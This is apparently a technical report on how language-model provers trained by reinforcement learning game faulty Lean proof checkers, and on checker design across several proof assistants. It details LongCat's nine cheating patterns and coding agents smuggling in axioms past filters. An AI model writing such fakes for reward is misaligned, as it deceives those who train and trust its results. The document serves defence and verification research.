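The faulty route passes four times as often as an honest attempt, so the ratio of invalid to valid proofs grows fourfold each round, from 1:99 to 4:99 to 16:99. There is little to notice for the first two or three rounds, but by round 6 the acceptance rate has tripled and the prover's real success rate has fallen by almost three quarters.

Even if a better checker cut the invalid share of the first acceptances to 0.1%, the fourfold growth would make up the difference in under two rounds. Whether the fault works on unsolvable problems matters more. If it worked only on the 400 solvable problems, and only half the time, it would have no advantage and the invalid share would stay at 1%.

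A laboratory may keep only one proof per problem for variety, which can increase the share of fakes in its training data. This discards the extra valid proofs of easy problems, which would otherwise dilute the fakes. With 32 attempts at each problem in round 1, about 9% of the proofs it kept would be invalid, because a single fake is enough to put an unsolvable problem into the data.

This model's prover never gets better at honest proofs and learns nothing from rejected attempts, and either kind of learning could slow the spread. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a more general condition for when correctness falls. Let p be the share of attempts that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are fake, so that p(1 − q) of all attempts are correct. Correctness falls when p times the rate of change of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of change of p. In a simulation,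 two settings began with the same p and q and differed only in what the rejected attempts looked like. Correctness soon declined in one while the reward rose, but both rose throughout in the other. A false acceptance can therefore die out, but nobody can tell from the first round whether it will.

This danger has appeared in experiments with language models outside Lean. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on deliberately faulty checkers and used an exact checker to measure the true reward of every answer. Training on the main faulty checker reduced the model's true reward in every replication, significantly in most. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a small model trained to grade mathematics answers began to diverge from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 training iterations. This second result is weaker because GPT-4o also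 makes mistakes.

### The LongCat prover at step 80

The best-documented case in Lean since DeepSeek's is in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper by the LongCat team at Meituan, a Chinese technology company. The paper describes a model with 560 billion parameters that writes formal statements and proofs and can call Lean while it works. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed jumped.

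The team traced the cause to its own reward check, which it had based on an existing open-source pipeline. The check compiled each file with Lean 4.15 and confirmed that the file contained the target theorem as given. But the prover could edit everything around the theorem, including imports, helper definitions and instances, and had learned to cheat there. The team sorted the tricks into nine patterns. The last column lists the check described earlier that should catch each one.

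| Pattern | What the file does | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered theorem | Proves something trivial under the required name | Comparing compiled statements |
| Early stop | Tells Lean to stop reading before the real theorem | Comparing statements, since the theorem is missing |
| Unproved assumption | Declares an axiom or opaque definition that gives the result | Axiom list |
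| New syntax or metaprograms | Changes how Lean processes the proof, or suppresses its errors | Replay in a separate process |
| Unsafe code | Switches off Lean's safety checks and reasons in a circle | Comparing statements, since the result is not an ordinary theorem |
| Added variables | Adds a contradictory assumption for the whole file | Comparing statements |
| Redefined concepts | Gives a name in the statement a new meaning | Comparing statements and definitions |
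| Local instances | Changes what an operation such as divisibility means | Comparing statements |
| Altered prerequisites | Changes a definition supplied with the problem | Comparing definitions |

None of the nine needs a kernel bug. The early stop also defeats a script that adds `#print axioms` at the end of the file and only searches the output for `sorryAx`, because Lean never reaches the command.

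The team fixed this by filtering the source text. The team wrote a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, a record of how each command is built from its parts. The filter parses the original problem and the submitted proof, compares the two trees, and rejects the proof if it has changed the problem or added a forbidden component. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the new check. To measure the effect, they ran both versions of the prover on 1,024 training problems.

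| Check applied | Prover that had learned to cheat (step 100) | Prover after the repair (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax trees also match | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Of the 999 proofs that the old check would have rewarded, 713 (71%) were fakes. That share is close to the one at round 5 of the model above, though a round is not the same as a training step. The cheating prover also produced fewer valid proofs, 286 against 499, with about the same amount of training. It may still have been able to write the missing proofs but produced fakes instead because they were easier.

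The repair did not end the behaviour. The filter still rejected 203 of the 702 proofs from the repaired prover that passed the old check. Some of these may have been genuine proofs that used a forbidden feature, such as a local instance, for a good reason.

The filter is also the only evidence that the 499 are valid, and the paper's examples show that it is not a complete check. One sketch, for a 1969 Putnam problem, uses `native_decide` to prove that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The kernel could easily confirm this harmless fact, but comparator would reject a finished proof that contained the step.

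### What other developers report

In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) describe the Axiom Math service that includes `verify_proof`. They warn that a lenient checker would train a prover to exploit the check instead of proving theorems. They also report that in FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc., the coding agents Codex and OpenCode both submitted solutions that passed an ordinary build through a workaround in the elaborator. One of them assembled the word "axiom" from two pieces while Lean was running, so a filter searching the file for that word would miss it, though the resulting axiom still appeared in the axiom list. A filter that bans all metaprograms, as LongCat's does, should also stop it.

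Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The evidence does not support "any". In Vamshi and Yang's audit, Goedel's prover had no invalid successes, though it ran on the same Lean version and server as DeepSeek's. A prover can only learn a trick that it tries. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues' advice to use the strictest available check as the reward is sound, because the laboratory can't know in advance which tricks its prover will try.

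### Servers that check proofs in bulk

Starting Lean and loading Mathlib takes several seconds, often longer than checking the proof. Kimina Lean Server avoids most of this delay by keeping a pool of Lean processes running. It splits each submitted file into its import lines and the rest, then sends the rest to a process that has already loaded those imports. It returns Lean's messages, the time taken and, on request, a record of every tactic with the goals before and after it. This is the same evidence an ordinary build provides, so anyone who wants a list of axioms or a comparison of statements has to add them.

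Each process runs the Lean REPL, documented in Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*. The REPL numbers the environment that each command produces, and a later command can start from any earlier environment by giving its number. Three requests might look like this.

```json
{ "cmd": "import Mathlib" }
{ "cmd": "(first candidate)", "env": 0 }
{ "cmd": "(second candidate)", "env": 0 }
```

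Both candidates start from environment 0, which contains only Mathlib, so the second can't cite anything the first declared. If a bug in the client made the second start from environment 1, the second could use the first candidate's theorems and axioms.

Numbered environments do not fully isolate candidates, because they all share some of the process's memory. A metaprogram in the first candidate can change that shared memory, and the change remains when the second is checked. The second might then pass or fail because of something outside its own text, and the training program would reward or punish the wrong attempt. A candidate that crashes the process or uses up its memory can also spoil later checks.

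AXLE therefore runs each request in its own sandboxed process, with Mathlib already loaded. Xin and colleagues compared it with Kimina on 5,000 competition proofs, using an 8-core machine. Kimina checked 2.13 proofs a second and AXLE checked 2.09, compared with 1.03 when Lean was started afresh for each proof. All three methods gave the same verdict on every proof. Isolation reduced throughput by only about 2%, so there is little reason to let candidate proofs share a process.

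Kimina's developers report much higher speeds on larger machines. With 64 cores, the server checked 9,419 proofs in just under 8 minutes, or about 20 a second. The next fastest tool, LeanInteract, took 13 minutes, and Kimina itself took 15 and a half when it didn't reuse loaded imports. However, all of these proofs were valid, and a prover in training produces many failed proofs that are slow to check. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) needed about 420 seconds to check a batch of 1,024 candidates with 64 Lean processes, or 2.4 a second. Checking took up 40% of each training step and left expensive graphics processors idle.

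They also found that a short time limit produces false rejections. When they gave more time to proofs that had exceeded the 60-second limit, 58% of those that finished were valid. False rejections waste good proofs, but they don't teach the prover to cheat.

One hybrid scheme saves time by running Lean alongside a language model trained to predict Lean's verdict. After about 90 seconds, the predictor's output determines the reward for every candidate proof that Lean has not finished checking. Training steps became 31% shorter. After one pass through the training data, the prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems with one attempt per problem, compared with 62.4% when trained with Lean alone.

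The predictor was 87.8% accurate and recognised 97.4% of the valid proofs on the benchmark, so most of its mistakes were false acceptances. The published figures imply that about 22% of the proofs it accepted were invalid. Lean corrects many of these errors in the hybrid scheme, but proofs that are slow to check are more likely to go to the predictor, and a prover could learn to write slow proofs that look right. One pass through the data is too short a test to rule this out.

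### Which check to run when

Xin and colleagues also timed three strict checkers on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, using 16 cores and running four requests at a time. The table shows how long one machine would need to check a million candidates at those speeds. Axiom Math was timing its own product, although the other two checkers do more work.

| Check | Cores | Median time per proof | One million candidates |
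|---|---|---|---|
| Compile, Kimina | 8 | 0.75 s | 5.4 days |
| Compile, AXLE | 8 | 1.05 s | 5.5 days |
| Compile, new Lean process each time | 8 | 5.14 s | 11 days |
| `verify_proof` | 16 | 0.97 s | 27 days |
| SafeVerify | 16 | 10.1 s | 108 days |
| comparator | 16 | 95.7 s | 445 days |

The upper three rows and the lower three come from different sets of proofs, so the increase from 5 days to 27 does not measure how much time stricter checking adds. Xin and colleagues write that `verify_proof` adds little to compile time.

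`verify_proof` agreed with comparator on all 938 requests for which comparator reached a verdict within ten minutes. This is limited evidence that `verify_proof` accepts only valid proofs, because 880 of those verdicts were rejections and only 58 proofs passed both. If 1% of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts were invalid, the rate at which the model above began, a sample of 58 would contain no invalid proofs more than half the time.

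SafeVerify rejected 7 proofs that both other tools accepted, because of how Lean names private helper definitions in different files. These were 12% of the valid proofs in the sample.

A sensible schedule has four stages:

1. **Before training**, run the reward check on a collection of known fakes and don't start until it rejects them all. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends this for checkers of code and tool calls. For Lean, the collection could include the nine LongCat patterns, the DeepSeek proofs and the Lean Kernel Arena's invalid tests.
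2. **On every candidate**, compile in a separate process with a patched version of Lean, compare the compiled statement with the laboratory's own copy, and allow only the three standard axioms. A source filter costs almost nothing, so it is worth adding in front.
3. **On every accepted proof**, replay it with comparator. The prover can get its reward at once from the quick check, while the replay runs in the background. If the two disagree, stop the run, find out why, and return to a saved copy of the prover from before the first bad proof. No proof should enter a stored dataset before its replay.
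4. **Before publication**, check each proof that counts towards a result again on a machine that has never run the prover's code, with current versions of at least two kernels. A person should read the statements.

Suppose the quick check accepts 200,000 of the million candidates. On one machine, `verify_proof` would take 27 days for all million, and comparator would take 89 days for the accepted ones. At Milikic and colleagues' pace, training on a million candidates takes about 980 steps and 12 days, so ten 16-core machines could keep up with both checks. The real number might be higher, because comparator's timing comes mostly from proofs it rejected, and accepted proofs may take longer to replay. Even so, this is a modest amount of computing for a laboratory that can train a large prover. Rechecking 1,000 proofs for publication would take about 11 hours on one machine.

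Partial proofs need an exception in the second stage. To save space, LongCat's search, for example, gives the prover its already proved lemmas as axioms, so a strict axiom check would reject every intermediate file. The final check must run on the assembled proof, with every lemma in full. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) follows this rule, using quick checks to guide the search and a fresh verification of the finished file to accept the proof. *LeanFlow* (2026) likewise treats its cached checks only as feedback.

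The team should also watch the acceptance rate. LongCat's team noticed the problem because the rate jumped. A trick that works on only a few problems, like DeepSeek's, produces no such jump, so only the replay would reveal it.

### What a benchmark report should state

A reader who sees "solved 41.5% of PutnamBench" needs to know several things before comparing the figure with another:

- **The exact versions of Lean and Mathlib.** The same invalid proof can fail differently, or not at all, on another version.
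- **The version of the benchmark and every statement changed.** LongCat's team replaced official statements that it judged unfaithful with versions written by its own model. Its judges of faithfulness were two other language models. The changes may be improvements, but the resulting 41.5% is hard to compare with scores on the official statements.
- **The allowed axioms**, and in particular whether native evaluation counts.
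- **The checker, its version and the kernels it ran.** The report should also name the check that served as the training reward. If the same program gave the rewards and the final score, any fault that the prover learned to exploit raises both.
- **The number of attempts and the time limit for each problem.**
- **The proofs.** Outsiders could recheck DeepSeek's miniF2F score within days because the files were public, whereas the PutnamBench score stayed uncertain for a month.

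Papers about a single theorem sometimes do this better than benchmark papers. *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) proves that no network of 266 points exists in which every point has 45 neighbours, no two neighbours have a neighbour in common, and any two points that aren't neighbours have exactly nine in common. It gives the Lean version, the exact Mathlib revision, a script that checks the axioms, and the revisions of nanoda and the export program. It also notes that the exporter needed a changed version setting to match Lean 4.33.1, which saves time for anyone repeating the check.

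## The same problem in Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath

Rocq, like Lean, stores the finished proof term, so a judge can re-check the proof without running its author's code. Isabelle and HOL Light normally discard the proof and keep only the theorem, so the judge has no stored proof to re-check. A Metamath file is itself the finished proof and contains no code to run.

### Rocq: plugins and a separate checker

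Rocq is Lean's closest relative. Here is the theorem `swap` again.

```coq
Theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p /\ q -> q /\ p.
Proof.
  intros [hp hq]. split; assumption.
Qed.

Print Assumptions swap.
```

Rocq processes the file one command at a time. The manual for version 8.11, from when the system was still called Coq, describes tactics as programs that build proofs. Here they produce a proof term, which the kernel checks at `Qed`. The last command is the equivalent of Lean's `#print axioms`. For this theorem it prints "Closed under the global context", meaning that the proof uses no axioms. It also reports when an author has switched off one of the kernel's tests, such as the check that recursive functions always finish.

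An ordinary Rocq tactic can do less than a Lean metaprogram and cannot open a network connection. But some commands write files, and a file can load a plugin, which is compiled OCaml that runs inside the Rocq process and can do anything the user can. A judge who accepts only source text and never installs a plugin written by the submitter faces much less risk than one who checks Lean files.

Rocq's kernel also has two fast ways to evaluate an expression. `vm_compute` translates the expression into instructions for a small virtual machine written in C. `native_compute` translates it into OCaml, calls the OCaml compiler and loads the result. The proof term records which method to use, and the kernel repeats the calculation when it checks the term. `Print Assumptions` lists neither method, because Rocq treats both as part of the kernel, whereas Lean's native evaluation leaves an axiom that a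 reader can refuse. The virtual machine has had bugs, including one that confused the cases of data types with more than 256 cases, which was enough to prove `False`.

The stronger check is `rocqchk`, a separate program that reads .vo files, Rocq's counterpart to .olean files.

```
rocqchk -o Swap.vo
```

Rocq's standalone checker, `rocqchk`, checks every definition and proof in a compiled file and in the libraries the file uses. According to the Rocq Prover documentation, users can run it to confirm that nobody has forged a compiled library, and malicious tactics cannot affect it because it runs as a separate program. It does not check notation or short names, so a forged library could attach the short name `False` to the proposition `True`. A reader would then see what looks like a proof of `False`, although the real `False`, under its full name, would still have no proof.

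The option `-o` prints a summary of the assumptions. According to the manual page that Arch Linux distributes, `-admit` marks a module and everything it depends on as trusted, and `-norec` checks a module without its dependencies. Both of these options weaken the check and are unsafe on files from the submitter.

`rocqchk` does not check that the theorem proved is the one the judge wanted. The judge can state the wanted theorem in a module type, which is a list of names and statements that another module has to supply.

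```coq
Module Type Challenge.
  Parameter swap : forall p q : Prop, p /\ q -> q /\ p.
End Challenge.
```

The judge then has Rocq check that the submitted module implements `Challenge`, and the kernel compares the statements. With plugins excluded, this is roughly equivalent to Lean's challenge and solution files.

Rocq is weaker on independent kernels. `rocqchk` shares code with the official kernel, so it can repeat the kernel's mistakes. A contributor to *Understanding the Coq kernel*, a discussion on the system's forum, wrote that the kernel had long contained very complex parts that threaten its consistency. They added that no paper fully describes the implementation and that an attempt at a separate checker in Rust had made little recent progress. They thought the most promising effort was MetaCoq, a project to formalise Rocq's logic and verify a checker for it inside Rocq. The seven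 proofs of `False` that Claude found in Rocq in March 2026 suggest that the complaint about complexity was fair.

### A type that only the kernel can construct

Isabelle and HOL Light protect their theorems by a method that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s. As Isabelle's co-creator Lawrence Paulson explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs and quickly filled the memory of a shared computer that could address little more than 1 MB. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to carry out the steps of a proof without recording them and to keep only the resulting theorem. Paulson calls systems that work this way "LCF-style".

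Since no proof remains to check afterwards, the system has to prevent anyone from making a theorem improperly. Milner used the programming language to do this. HOL Light's kernel, about 500 lines of OCaml, is an example. This is a small part of what the kernel offers to the rest of the system.

```ocaml
type thm
val dest_thm  : thm -> term list * term
val REFL      : term -> thm
val EQ_MP     : thm -> thm -> thm
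val new_axiom : term -> thm
```

The first line declares an abstract type of theorems, which hides how the kernel represents them. Any program can use `dest_thm` to read a theorem's assumptions and conclusion, but the kernel provides no function that assembles a theorem from those two parts. `REFL` takes an expression t and returns the theorem t = t. `EQ_MP` takes the theorem a = b and the theorem a, and returns the theorem b. The other rules are about as simple. OCaml won't compile a program that tries to make a `thm` in any other way, so even the most elaborate tactic must ultimately call these functions. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) states the principle that a theorem can only come from applying inference rules to axioms or other theorems.

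People who prefer stored proofs object that without them a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because the system produces no certificate that someone else could check. Paulson concedes this, but answers that proof objects take up a lot of space and that Rocq's users have many tricks for keeping them small.

An LCF-style prover has only the compiler's type rules to protect its kernel from the rest of the program, whereas an operating system makes the processor keep other programs out of its kernel's memory. In *PVS GPLed*, a thread on the mailing list of the proof assistant Mizar, one participant thought it took quite some trust, and knowledge of the implementation, to believe that a small kernel makes thousands of other lines safe. Another answered that when he holds an object of type `thm`, he knows that its statement is provable, barring bugs in the kernel, because `thm` is an abstract type.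 His answer holds for programs that stay within the rules of the language, but OCaml includes an unchecked cast that makes the compiler treat any value as a value of any type.

### HOL Light: the proof is a program

A HOL Light proof is a piece of OCaml.

```ocaml
let SWAP = prove
 (`!p q. p /\ q ==> q /\ p`,
  REPEAT STRIP_TAC THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC[]);;
```

To check a HOL Light proof, the judge loads its file into a running OCaml session that already contains the kernel. HOL Light has no separate stage in which only data remain. The script can start other programs, declare axioms, and redefine `prove` or the function that prints theorems. The command `axioms()` lists every axiom the session has accepted, but the judge has to type it into the same session the script ran in. This is a good check for a colleague's proof, but for a hostile one it has the same weakness as adding `#print axioms`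 to the end of a submitted Lean file.

One remedy is to record each call to the kernel and replay the record in another kernel. Several systems share HOL Light's logic or something very close to it, and Isabelle can import recorded HOL Light proofs, so the second kernel can be one written by different people in a different language. Recording and replaying takes extra work and is not part of normal use. Another remedy is to use Candle, a copy of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that covers the program down to its machine code. The proof guarantees that every theorem Candle exports is valid, whatever the user's scripts do.

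### Isabelle: ML code and oracles

An Isabelle file looks more like a document than a program, but it may contain programs too.

```isabelle
theory Swap imports Main begin

ML ‹writeln "any program can go here"›

theorem swap: "p ∧ q ⟹ q ∧ p" by simp

end
```

ML is the family of languages in which Milner's abstract type first appeared. Isabelle runs blocks of ML code in the same process as its kernel. These blocks can call the operating system, so a judge needs to run them in a sandbox, as with Lean.

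Isabelle also has an official way to bypass the kernel. An oracle is a function that turns a statement into a theorem without proving it. Isabelle attaches the oracle's name to the theorem and to everything derived from it, and the command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles a theorem depends on. `sorry` works as an oracle, and so do two fast evaluation methods. The method `eval` translates definitions into ML, runs the result and accepts the answer. *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (Haftmann, 2025) explains that the same translator can also produce OCaml, Haskell and Scala. The other method, normalization by evaluation, compiles an expression into a program that simplifies it, and can handle expressions that contain unknowns.

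Isabelle's list of oracles has not always been complete. In an older mailing-list thread with Kubota, someone showed how to remove the mark that `sorry` leaves. The author uses `sorry` to prove something false while declaring that the natural numbers satisfy a certain set of properties, and then uses those properties as if they were ordinary facts. Later versions of Isabelle track such declarations.

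The ordinary check is `isabelle build`, which processes whole projects without a user present. It is supposed to refuse `sorry`, but the December 2025 release accepted it. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) explains that a default setting made the build treat commands as if someone were typing them, and interactive users are allowed to leave gaps. The developers replaced the release in January. Anyone who relied on a successful build in the meantime could have accepted an unfinished proof, much as DeepSeek did with Lean 4.9.0, though the list of oracles would have revealed the gap.

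For a stricter check, a judge can make Isabelle record proof terms, which it does not do by default because they take up a lot of space. A separate program can then check the exported terms, such as the one Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf wrote and proved correct in Isabelle. But where a proof used an oracle, the exported proof contains only the oracle's name, so checking it does not verify the oracle's calculation.

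### Paulson's survey of soundness errors

In January 2026, Paulson wrote on his blog about soundness errors in proof assistants, including two of different kinds in his own system, Isabelle.

The older flaw, which Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published in 2015, involved Isabelle's check on definitions. In October 2014 a contributor to *formal proofs*, a thread on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, had offered as reassurance that nobody had found a flaw in Isabelle's trusted code for more than a decade. Isabelle prevented a constant from being defined in terms of itself, but it did not check for circular definitions that passed through a type. It therefore let an author define a type whose only values are True and c, and define c as the claim that this type has more than one member. If c is true, the two values coincide and the type has only one member, so c is false.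 If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true.

Fixing the problem took longer than diagnosing it. Nipkow and Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main maintainer, took part in a long exchange about it on the Isabelle mailing list. Nipkow pointed out that a solution, with code, had been available for a year. He said that certification agencies were now worried and that the matter was "not rocket science". Another participant, Tjark, noted that a white paper needed several pages of recommendations to mark out a safe subset of the language. Isabelle's 2016 release forbade such circular definitions.

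The other Isabelle case is a proof of `False` from February 2025, made through normalization by evaluation. Isabelle's developers had taken unusual care over this method. Aehlig and Nipkow (2008), in *Normalization by Evaluation*, proved in Isabelle that the result of a successful evaluation is equivalent to the input. But their proof is about a formal model, while the program that users run is ML code that no kernel inspects. *A Compiled Implementation of Normalization by Evaluation*, by Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow, describes both the model and the step that turns the method into a proof rule. The kernel was not at fault in 2025, because Isabelle did not use it to check the result.

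In December of that year, Isabelle's developers learned that a new version of Poly/ML, the compiler Isabelle runs on, could give the wrong answer when it shifted the bits of a negative number to the right. This could have made `eval` accept a false claim. They considered returning to an older compiler and checked whether Isabelle itself relied on the operation, then settled on a corrected version. Haftmann (2025), in *Incorrect result from signed right-shift when using Code_Target_Numeral*, found it interesting that nobody had noticed the error, since an Isabelle library already contained considerable tests of this kind of arithmetic. The developers added an explicit test for it.

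Paulson has long thought that people worry too much about soundness. In an earlier mailing-list thread with Schmalz, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. In 2022 he considered a contractor who hides a gap in a proof, perhaps by tampering with how the system displays formulas. Guarding against that would mean building the proof assistant with the methods of security engineering, which he said "smacks of paranoia". His view was reasonable when every author was a person with a reputation, but a machine prover rewarded when the checker accepts its proofs behaves much like the contractor.

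Paulson preferred proofs that people can read, with the intermediate claims written out, because a kernel does little to reassure sceptical mathematicians. A readable proof can also reveal a wrong definition, since the argument will not go as the reader expects. This is good advice for a proof of a few hundred lines.

### How much belongs in a kernel

In January Paulson remarked on Lean's good record. In a later post about the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic, he attributed the size of Lean's kernel to Lean storing proofs. He argued that only systems that keep proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

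A proof term that recorded every step of a long calculation would be enormous. Lean and Rocq avoid this by letting the kernel calculate, so a term can leave the kernel to evaluate both sides of an equation and compare them. The kernel then has to evaluate recursive functions, so it needs built-in rules for inductive types and must ensure that each function terminates. The only computation rule in HOL Light's kernel is that applying a function means substituting the argument. Code outside the kernel builds inductive types and recursive functions out of sets and logic, and every step passes through the kernel's simple rules. The derivation may take millions of steps, but HOL Light does not store them.

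Defenders of the larger kernel want proofs to contain runnable programs and regard calculation as a legitimate step of reasoning. Their better argument is speed. Isabelle's users also need long calculations, and when the simple rules are too slow they turn to `eval` or normalization, where the 2025 proof of `False` arose. A small kernel therefore moves the evaluator outside and labels its results. This still favours Paulson, because a judge can reject every theorem that carries such a label, while a Rocq user cannot tell from the list of assumptions that a proof used the virtual machine.

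His argument doesn't cover the 2015 error, which had nothing to do with evaluation or large kernels. Any system that allows definitions has to check them.

### Metamath: nothing to run

Metamath, which Norman Megill began in the 1990s, has no tactics, evaluation or elaboration. Here is `swap` as it could appear after the relevant part of Metamath's main library.

```
swap $p |- ( ( ph /\ ps ) -> ( ps /\ ph ) ) $=
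  wph wps wa wps wph wph wps simpr wph wps simpl jca $.
```

The first line is the statement, where `ph` and `ps` stand for any two propositions. The second line is the whole proof, a list of twelve labels that refer to earlier entries in the library. A verifier reads the labels from left to right and keeps a stack of results.

1. `wph wps wa` puts the two propositions on the stack and joins them into "ph and ps".
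2. `wps wph` adds the two propositions separately.
3. `wph wps simpr` adds a library theorem, that "ph and ps" implies ps.
4. `wph wps simpl` adds another, that "ph and ps" implies ph.
5. `jca` is the rule that if A implies B and A implies C, then A implies "B and C". The verifier takes all five entries off the stack. The first three tell it what to substitute for A, B and C, and the other two must then match the rule's conditions symbol for symbol.

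At the end of a Metamath proof, exactly one entry must remain on the stack, and it must be identical to the statement being proved. A verifier does little more than substitute and compare text and check that certain variables stay distinct. A complete verifier takes a few hundred lines of Python, and more than a dozen exist, in several languages. The Metamath library's maintainers run several of them on every change.

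Bugs have turned up in some of these verifiers too. A short program can still fail to check a condition, and one written in C can mishandle a malformed file. But a judge can easily obtain and run four or five verifiers, and none of the submitter's code runs alongside them.

Metamath has no separate notion of a definition, so every new definition is technically an axiom, and the verifier accepts any axiom. Another program has to confirm that new definitions merely introduce abbreviations, a check that the other systems mostly do themselves. For a submitted proof, the simple rule is to use the judge's own copy of the library and allow no new axioms. The judge should also compare any hypotheses in force around the theorem, since an extra one weakens the result just as a stray `variable` does in Lean. After that, comparing the text of the statement is enough, because nothing in the file can change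 what a plus sign means.

Metamath proofs are long because they can't rely on calculation and have to spell out even routine arithmetic. People write them with the help of other programs, which may be as complicated as any tactic, but those programs finish running before the judge sees the file. Lean's export format gives a judge much the same advantage, though at a later stage and with a far more complicated checker.

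### The designs side by side

| System | Code a submission can run | What has to be correct | Independent rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Any program, through metaprograms | The kernel and Lean's runtime | Easy, through exported proofs and several other kernels |
| Rocq | Tactics and commands, or any program through a plugin | A large kernel, with two fast evaluators | Easy with `rocqchk`, but that shares the kernel's code |
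| Isabelle | Any program, through ML blocks | A small kernel, the ML compiler and every oracle used | Possible if Isabelle recorded proof terms |
| HOL Light | Any program, since the script is one | About 500 lines and the OCaml system | Possible if someone recorded the kernel's steps |
| Metamath | None | A few hundred lines, and the axioms | Very easy, with many small verifiers |

Researchers have trained provers in all five systems. A group at Google used HOL Light in 2019, and OpenAI's first language-model prover, GPT-f, worked in Metamath in 2020. Most of the large training runs since then have used Lean. There seems to be no published case of a learned prover exploiting a fault in Rocq, Isabelle, HOL Light or Metamath to gain a reward. Claude did find bugs in Rocq, but it had been asked to look for them. Because there has been so little large-scale training outside Lean, the absence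 of cases is weak evidence of how well the other designs would resist such exploits.

How a prover submits its work may matter more than which system it uses. Google's prover chose tactics and arguments from a list and never wrote OCaml, so it could not redefine `prove`. Current language models write whole scripts. In February, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) pointed to a change to HOL Light's public code containing textbook mathematics proofs that a language model had translated into HOL Light. He called HOL Light a proof checker that "has survived particularly intense audits". Those audits are good evidence about its 500-line kernel, but a judge who loads a model's script into the same session is also trusting that the script doesn't tamper with the kernel.

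## How the largest AI-written proofs of 2026 were checked

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published Lean proofs of three famous results, each too long for anyone to read line by line. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. As with any submitted file, a reader can check which statement each one proves, which axioms it uses, whether a kernel accepted it, and whether the submitter's code could have interfered with the kernel's check.

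### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of his proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from the researcher Tianyi Peng.

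According to Anthropic, Lean accepted the proof, the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's. Mathlib's statement is one line when written out in full.

```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Comparing the whole statement also shows that no exponent is missing. Kevin Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the new argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17 and other mathematicians had already formalized the smaller cases. A referee would have to confirm that these cases together cover every exponent. A Lean proof that left out the exponent 5 would not have the type above, so the comparison would fail.

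The way the agents worked made it essential to check the complete library. They used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps theorem statements and proofs in separate files, which presumably let one agent build on a statement that another had yet to prove. A library assembled this way could look finished while still missing a proof. The axiom list rules that out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, says that no `sorry` remains.

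Buzzard compiled the code, ran comparator on it and reported on 4 September that it checks out. He was a good outside checker because he has a £1 million grant to formalize the theorem over five years, so he knows the mathematics, and he had no reason to be lenient with a rival.

He does not give the version of Lean in his post or say whether he turned on nanoda. The version matters because Claude's run lasted from 7 to 17 August, and Lean 4.33.1, which repaired two soundness bugs in the kernel's logic, came out on 21 August. If the project stayed on the version it was written for, comparator would have used the unrepaired kernel. Press coverage also mentions a second, independently written kernel, but nanoda shared one of the two bugs. Nothing suggests that the proof exploits either bug, and replaying it with current kernels would settle whether it does.

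Anthropic also gave Buzzard access to a machine with 500 GB of memory. If he ran comparator there, the submitter controlled the hardware, which comparator's rules do not allow when the proof may be hostile. The code is public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the run.

These gaps matter little, because the theorem did not need the check. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of it, and he writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization. A fault would have invalidated Anthropic's claim to a formal proof, but not the theorem itself.

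### Navier–Stokes: two different doubts

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with the speed of a fluid growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether this can happen. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

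Some people doubted that the proof was valid, and others doubted that it solved the prize problem. People often conflated the two doubts, although they call for different evidence.

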